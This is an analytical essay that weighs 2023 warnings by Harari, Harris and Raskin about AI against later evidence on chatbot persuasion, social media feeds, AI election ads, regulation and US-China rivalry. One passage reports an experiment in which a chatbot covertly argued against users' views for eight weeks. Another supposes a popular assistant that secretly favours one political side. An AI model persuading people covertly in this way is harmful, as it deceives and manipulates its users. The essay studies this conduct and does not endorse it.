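A large effect in an experiment may not carry over to a society. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments pay participants to receive the message, but voters outside an experiment can ignore the chatbot.

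Chatbots can change people's political opinions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. In research published in Nature in 2025, chatbots talked to voters about real candidates. In the United States, conversations of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The shift was about ten points in Canada and Poland, according to Brewminate's summary.

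In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot could only argue when users raised the subject, and few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day. On a subject that users bring up constantly, such as their health or their marriage, it would have many more chances to persuade them.

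Effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of their participants, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was already undetectable when the researchers tested it after four and a half months.

To illustrate how these factors combine, imagine a state with a million voters, and suppose that moving a person's opinion by one point changes one vote in a hundred, which is a generous estimate of the chatbot's effect. A campaign's chatbot texts every voter. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in the 2026 midterms, 1.7 percent of the voters whom one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. The last row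 is for a hypothetical popular assistant, used by half the electorate, that covertly favours one side.

| Illustrative case | Voters affected | Effect in points | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who replies has a full conversation just before the vote | 17,000 | 12.9 | about 2,200 |
| Only 15 percent of those who reply do so | 2,550 | 12.9 | about 330 |
| The same people, voting ten months later | 2,550 | 1.9 | about 50 |
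| Half the electorate uses a covertly biased assistant | 500,000 | 1 | 5,000 |

The weakest effect changes the most votes because it reaches so many people. This supports a part of Harari's argument that gets less attention than the cults and the fake friends. He warned in The Economist that people might come to rely on a single AI adviser as an "all-knowing oracle" and stop reading newspapers. Hackenburg and colleagues see a related risk that power could pass to the companies that build persuasive models and decide what they argue for.

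Experiments of this kind can also miss changes to a whole culture. They compare people who used a persuasive chatbot with people who did not, over weeks or months. If AI slowly changed what everyone reads, including the comparison group, the difference between the groups would not show it. There is good evidence on whether a chatbot can change an opinion, but much less on whether chatbots can change a culture over a generation.

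### Companions and new scriptures

The essay predicted that AI would form "intimate relationships with human beings". In the talk, Harris and Raskin expected companies to compete in a "race to intimacy", and gave the example of Replika, which sells chatbot friends. Harari called intimacy the most efficient weapon in a political battle. He pointed to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job in 2022 after claiming publicly that a chatbot was sentient. Harari thought the claim was probably false, but asked what else AI could get people to do if it could get someone to risk a well-paid job.

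Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, but this warmth doesn't appear to be what changed minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and it lost its advantage, ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned fell by nearly 12 points, while ratings of feeling understood fell by about 7.

This does not settle the matter, because the persuaders in these experiments were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. Velez and colleagues came closer to a relationship by giving people the same chatbot for eight weeks, but using an assistant for two months is very different from being in love with one. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night may also raise the subjects on which it could influence them. The persuasion experiments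 have tested the essay's fear of influence through intimacy less than its other fears.

The essay also imagined AI writing "holy books for new cults". Harari based this idea on QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose followers collected and interpreted anonymous online messages as if they were sacred texts. Costello and colleagues' experiments make an AI-written equivalent plausible, since their models could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. But a cult also needs members who spread its beliefs, and the results on this were less worrying. Participants wrote mock social media posts after talking to the AI. Conversations promoting a conspiracy theory had little effect on what they wrote, while conversations debunking one had a large effect. AI is of more immediate use to movements that already exist. The AI Security Institute cites reports that extremist groups are using it to expand their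 recruitment.

### The "last human election"

Raskin said that 2024 would be the last human election. He mainly meant that the side with more computing power would win, not that an AI would stand for president. Humans might remain as figureheads, but AI would write the messages, test them across the whole population and run bots that spent years building relationships with voters. The essay made a milder version of this claim about 2028. In his Economist article, Harari expected trouble sooner and asked readers to imagine mass-produced political content and fake news in the 2024 race.

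2024 was too early for AI to matter much in political advertising. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this sum was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, which puts the 2024 total at roughly $60,000 or less. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put total ad spending above $7 billion by late October, so even in 2026 AI's share was under 3 percent. Many viewers would not have known that the ads were made with AI, since more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

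Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 percent of the AI advertisements, but the Republicans lost heavily. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents imitated most often in deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas. Tadepalli adds that if AI messages had caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

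Foreign influence operations have also struggled to find an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, in which none of the five cases scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. The essay warned that AI would "gush out a flood" of cultural artifacts. This has begun to happen in politics, but people have no more time to read the material than they did before.

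Raskin's prediction was about bots that talk to voters, so advertisements are a poor test of it. Campaigns began using such bots in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. The low reply rate suggests the chatbots are far from deciding elections, though campaigns have two more years to improve them before the next presidential vote. People are also still in charge of them. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI", told CBS that using the chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

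## The lesson from social media and the case for slowing down

In March 2023 chatbots were too new for anyone to know how they would affect a country, so Harari and colleagues turned to social media, where AI had for years been choosing what people saw. They wrote that this "very primitive" AI had increased polarisation, undermined mental health and "unraveled democracy". Researchers have since tested parts of this claim in large experiments on real users.

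### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics change what consenting users saw on two of its platforms, Facebook and Instagram. The first results appeared in July 2023, four months after the essay.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the usual feed with one that put the newest posts first. If selecting posts for engagement makes people hostile, this change should make them less hostile. Users spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months they disagreed about issues as much as before. Their dislike of the other party, which political scientists call affective polarisation, did not fall significantly either. On Facebook, uncivil content fell by almost half in the new feed, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, according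 to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

Another common worry is the echo chamber, in which people hear only from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from about 54 to 36 percent for 23,377 users. Three months of this had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which would move a person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. One likely reason is that politics made up only 7 percent of what the median user saw.

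In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people $150 to leave a platform for the six weeks before the vote and compared them with people who left for one week. Among 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 SD, which could be due to chance. Turnout and belief in the legitimacy of the election barely changed. People who left Facebook for six weeks were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, but they also knew less about the news.

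Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, who said that Meta's control of the agenda limited the researchers' independence. Wagner still called the studies rigorous, and Meta had no power to block their publication.

### Two experiments on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment done without a platform's help. The researchers built a browser extension that reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as support for political violence and hostility to the other party. The extension moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed for some users and showed more of these posts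 to others.

After a week, people who saw fewer such posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports no detectable difference between the parties.

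Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the feed as X had designed it. For seven weeks in 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. Switching feeds in either direction did not affect how people felt about the other party. But people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted 0.12 standard deviations to the right in their views on policy and current events. For example, 25 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

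Turning the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. Some users had followed conservative activists the algorithm showed them, and they kept following those activists afterwards. Gauthier and colleagues think this may explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect from turning off Facebook's algorithm, which had already been shaping people's habits for years. Gauthier's team also warns that the quarter of users who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from everyone else.

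| Change | Duration | Effect on feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | 3 months | None detected |
| A third less like-minded content on Facebook (Nyhan and colleagues) | 3 months | None detected |
| Leaving Facebook or Instagram (Allcott and colleagues) | 6 weeks | 0.03 SD less hostile, possibly by chance |
| Fewer hostile political posts on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer |
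| More hostile political posts on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Algorithm switched on or off on X (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | None detected |

Hostile posts, then, make people a little more hostile. It is less clear whether people see those posts because platforms select for engagement. On X, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. But *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* found that tweets picked by Twitter's engagement ranking left readers with a worse opinion of the other side than tweets shown in chronological order.

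The same paper points out an effect that none of these experiments could detect. If angry posts spread further, politicians and journalists may learn to write angrily, and their words will reach everyone, including an experiment's comparison group.

### From feeds to democracy

Even if feeds polarise people somewhat, it doesn't follow that they "unraveled democracy". The experiments' closest measures of democracy were turnout and trust in elections, and giving up Facebook changed neither. Allcott and colleagues also cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, a quarter of a century before Facebook, so social media may have added to this growth but cannot have started it. The essay's own evidence is that most Republicans still doubted Joe Biden's victory, but another obvious cause of that doubt was Donald Trump's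 repeated claim that he had won.

The claim about mental health has better support, though the effects on adults are small. Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, found that six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Facebook gain would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. According to the full abstract, reprinted on Slashdot, people over 35 seemed to account for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram one. Another experiment, reported in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, also found that using Facebook lowered well-being. But the election project recruited only adults, and the investigation that Harari, Harris and Raskin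 linked to was about teenage girls.

### From the first contact to the second

Harris and Raskin attributed the harm of the first contact, social media, to engineers' instruction that the system maximise engagement. The instruction seemed innocent, and nobody intended the damage that followed. But Harris told the same audience that the new systems were "not even optimizing for anything particularly", and that the danger this time lay in what people could do with them, such as fraud or blackmail. To apply to chatbots, the explanation of social media's harm therefore needs the further prediction that companies will compete for an intimate place in their users' lives, as they once competed for attention.

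The commercial pressure and the speed do carry over from social media to AI. A week before the talk, Microsoft had begun to put access to its chatbot in the Windows 11 taskbar. But a feed shows users the highest-ranked posts by other people, while a chatbot answers the user's own question and can correct a mistake. Some of the chatbots in the persuasion experiments weakened belief in conspiracy theories this way. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to reduce a harm of social media. They found no significant loss of engagement, so platforms would not have that reason to refuse.

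Harari, Harris and Raskin ask why anyone should believe that humanity can align the new AI "to our benefit". Giansiracusa replied that alignment was not the difficulty, because chatbots, like feeds, would be "plenty aligned with the profits of the tech giants". He questioned whose benefit they would serve. Research on X supports his view. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found that the feed amplifies engaging posts that conflict with many users' own values, particularly those of Democrats, possibly because Democrats argue with posts they object to and the algorithm responds by showing them more. Such a feed helps a company sell advertising but serves its readers badly. A chatbot company funded by subscriptions has less reason to keep people talking, so how a company earns its money may matter more than whether its AI ranks posts or writes them.

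### Democracy as a conversation

Harari, Harris and Raskin argue that democracy is a conversation and conversation relies on language, so when language is hacked, the conversation breaks down and democracy becomes "untenable".

Voters can't judge a government if they don't know what it has done, which is why authoritarian rulers so often take over broadcasters and jail journalists. A flood of bots could also do harm, even without persuading anyone, because a legislator who receives 10,000 letters about a bill learns something about the voters only if voters wrote them.

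The last step in the sentence, that democracy cannot survive corrupted language, is the weakest. Trade relies on money, and it has always survived forgery because shopkeepers check banknotes and the police arrest forgers. Corrupted language could likewise make democracy worse without ending it. How much worse depends on institutions that the sentence doesn't mention.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy in 1991 as a system in which parties lose elections. On this view its core is the rule that losers leave office, and people can follow that rule even when they no longer listen to each other. The United States came close to testing this after the 2020 election. Millions of people rejected the result and a mob stormed the Capitol, but officials of both parties certified the votes, judges dismissed the lawsuits and Biden took office. Public conversation had failed badly,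 but the institutions held, partly because particular officials refused to go along with a lie, which required them to know what was true.

Harari later filled much of this gap in *Nexus* (2024), which still describes democracy as a conversation but puts equal weight on its "self-correcting mechanisms", such as courts, a free press and regular elections. A better question about AI is therefore whether it weakens the institutions that catch mistakes.

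### Acting before entanglement

Harari and colleagues fear that once societies depend on AI, "it will be too late" to repair the harm. In the talk, Harris and Raskin gave examples of dependence on social media: a teenager without an account is left out, journalists need the platforms to promote their work, and removing one of the companies would hurt the world economy.

The X experiment supports this for individuals, since switching the algorithm off did not undo its effects. But "too late" is too strong for whole societies. Governments imposed seat belts and unleaded petrol long after people had come to depend on cars. It is more defensible to argue that late regulation is slow and expensive, and that many people can die in the meantime, as they did with cars.

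David Collingridge described a problem with acting early in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, the technology is difficult to change. The essay warns about the difficulty of changing technology later but leaves out the difficulty of predicting its harms. A government that took the essay's warnings literally in 2023 might have concentrated on the 2024 election, in which AI turned out to matter little. More than a billion people now use AI, so the early period in which Harari, Harris and Raskin hoped to act is largely over.

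### Testing AI like a medicine

The essay models its proposal on drug trials, in which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it. A month later, in a passage from The Economist that Econlib quotes, Harari made the proposal more concrete by calling for an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator.

Trials can detect some dangers better than others. A tester can find out before release whether a model will help someone break into a computer network. But the essay is mostly about slow changes to a culture, which may appear only after millions of people have used a product for years. Judging by the 2020 experiments, Facebook would have passed a three-month trial for its effect on polarisation if a regulator had required one.

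The economist Pierre Lemieux, writing on Econlib, objected to having a regulator at all. He agreed that people might fall for AI propaganda, but thought it a "tragic illusion" that the state would protect them. A government in control of AI might use it against disobedient citizens, so he considered it safer to leave AI free and spread it among many individuals, companies and institutions. His objection is stronger for language than for medicine, because deciding which persuasive systems may operate gives an official influence over political debate that approving drugs does not.

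But spreading AI widely also has risks, and Harris and Raskin had just seen an example. Less than two weeks before their talk, Meta had released a language model to researchers who filled in a form, and within days someone leaked it to the message board 4chan. Against this background, they proposed that developers check who receives a model and pay for the harm if it leaks. In a 2025 TED talk, Harris warned against both giving AI's power to everyone and concentrating it in a few hands.

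Harris and Raskin asked for slower deployment, comparing the release of AI to testing nuclear weapons above ground, which governments had agreed to stop. Harris admitted that AI is much harder to contain, because a bomb needs uranium, while AI is more like calculus, which anyone can learn. In a television interview with Lester Holt, *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences* (2023), he said that asking one company to pause was unrealistic, and that companies could not police themselves and would have to stop together.

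One company has since done part of what the talk asked for. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. It first gave the model to selected corporations so that they could prepare defences. However, Anthropic was policing itself, which Harris had told Holt could not work, and the danger was to computer security, where risks are easier to test than a change in culture.

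### Would the West lose to China?

The essay answers this objection in two sentences, but the talk gives the reasoning:

1. Reckless deployment makes a society incoherent, and an incoherent democracy loses to China.
2. The Chinese government distrusts language models because it cannot control what they say, so it keeps them from its own public.
3. Chinese developers follow American ones and learn from the models they publish, so slower American releases would slow China too.
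4. Controls on the export of advanced chips preserve the American lead in the meantime.

The first premise rests on weak evidence from the history of social media. Later events have weakened the second and third. In 2023 Harris and Raskin worried about an American model leaking to China. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among open-weight models on an independent index on 3 December. American companies build on such models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples from a congressional report.

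If only American companies held back their releases, some of their customers could switch to Chinese models. The congressional report warns that removing these models later would take years. This is the kind of entanglement the essay warns about, but with a foreign supplier.

Part of the third premise still holds, because the strongest American models are still ahead and Chinese developers can train their own models on the American models' answers, a practice called distillation. The fourth premise has held up best. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed sources said that Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses all access to Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres. But chip controls slow China without slowing anyone in the West, so they don't address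 the first premise.

### Petitions, laws and talks

The month the essay appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which Harari, Harris and Raskin all signed. The talk had called for slower deployment. The letter went further and called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which they did not do.

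In October 2025 Harari also signed the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. He commented that superintelligence would probably break the operating system of human civilisation. He had used the same image in 2023, but the danger he now described was close to the one that Harris and Raskin had set aside in their talk.

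Lawmakers have adopted some of the milder ideas. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. A California law of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Neither law makes companies wait for a regulator's approval, as drug makers must. A revised EU directive comes closer to the talk's proposal on liability by treating software as a product whose maker must pay for harm from defects. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

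The United States and China, whose rivalry makes a slowdown difficult, have begun to talk about AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September 2026 Washington announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (2026), *The AI arms race has a new front*, China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.
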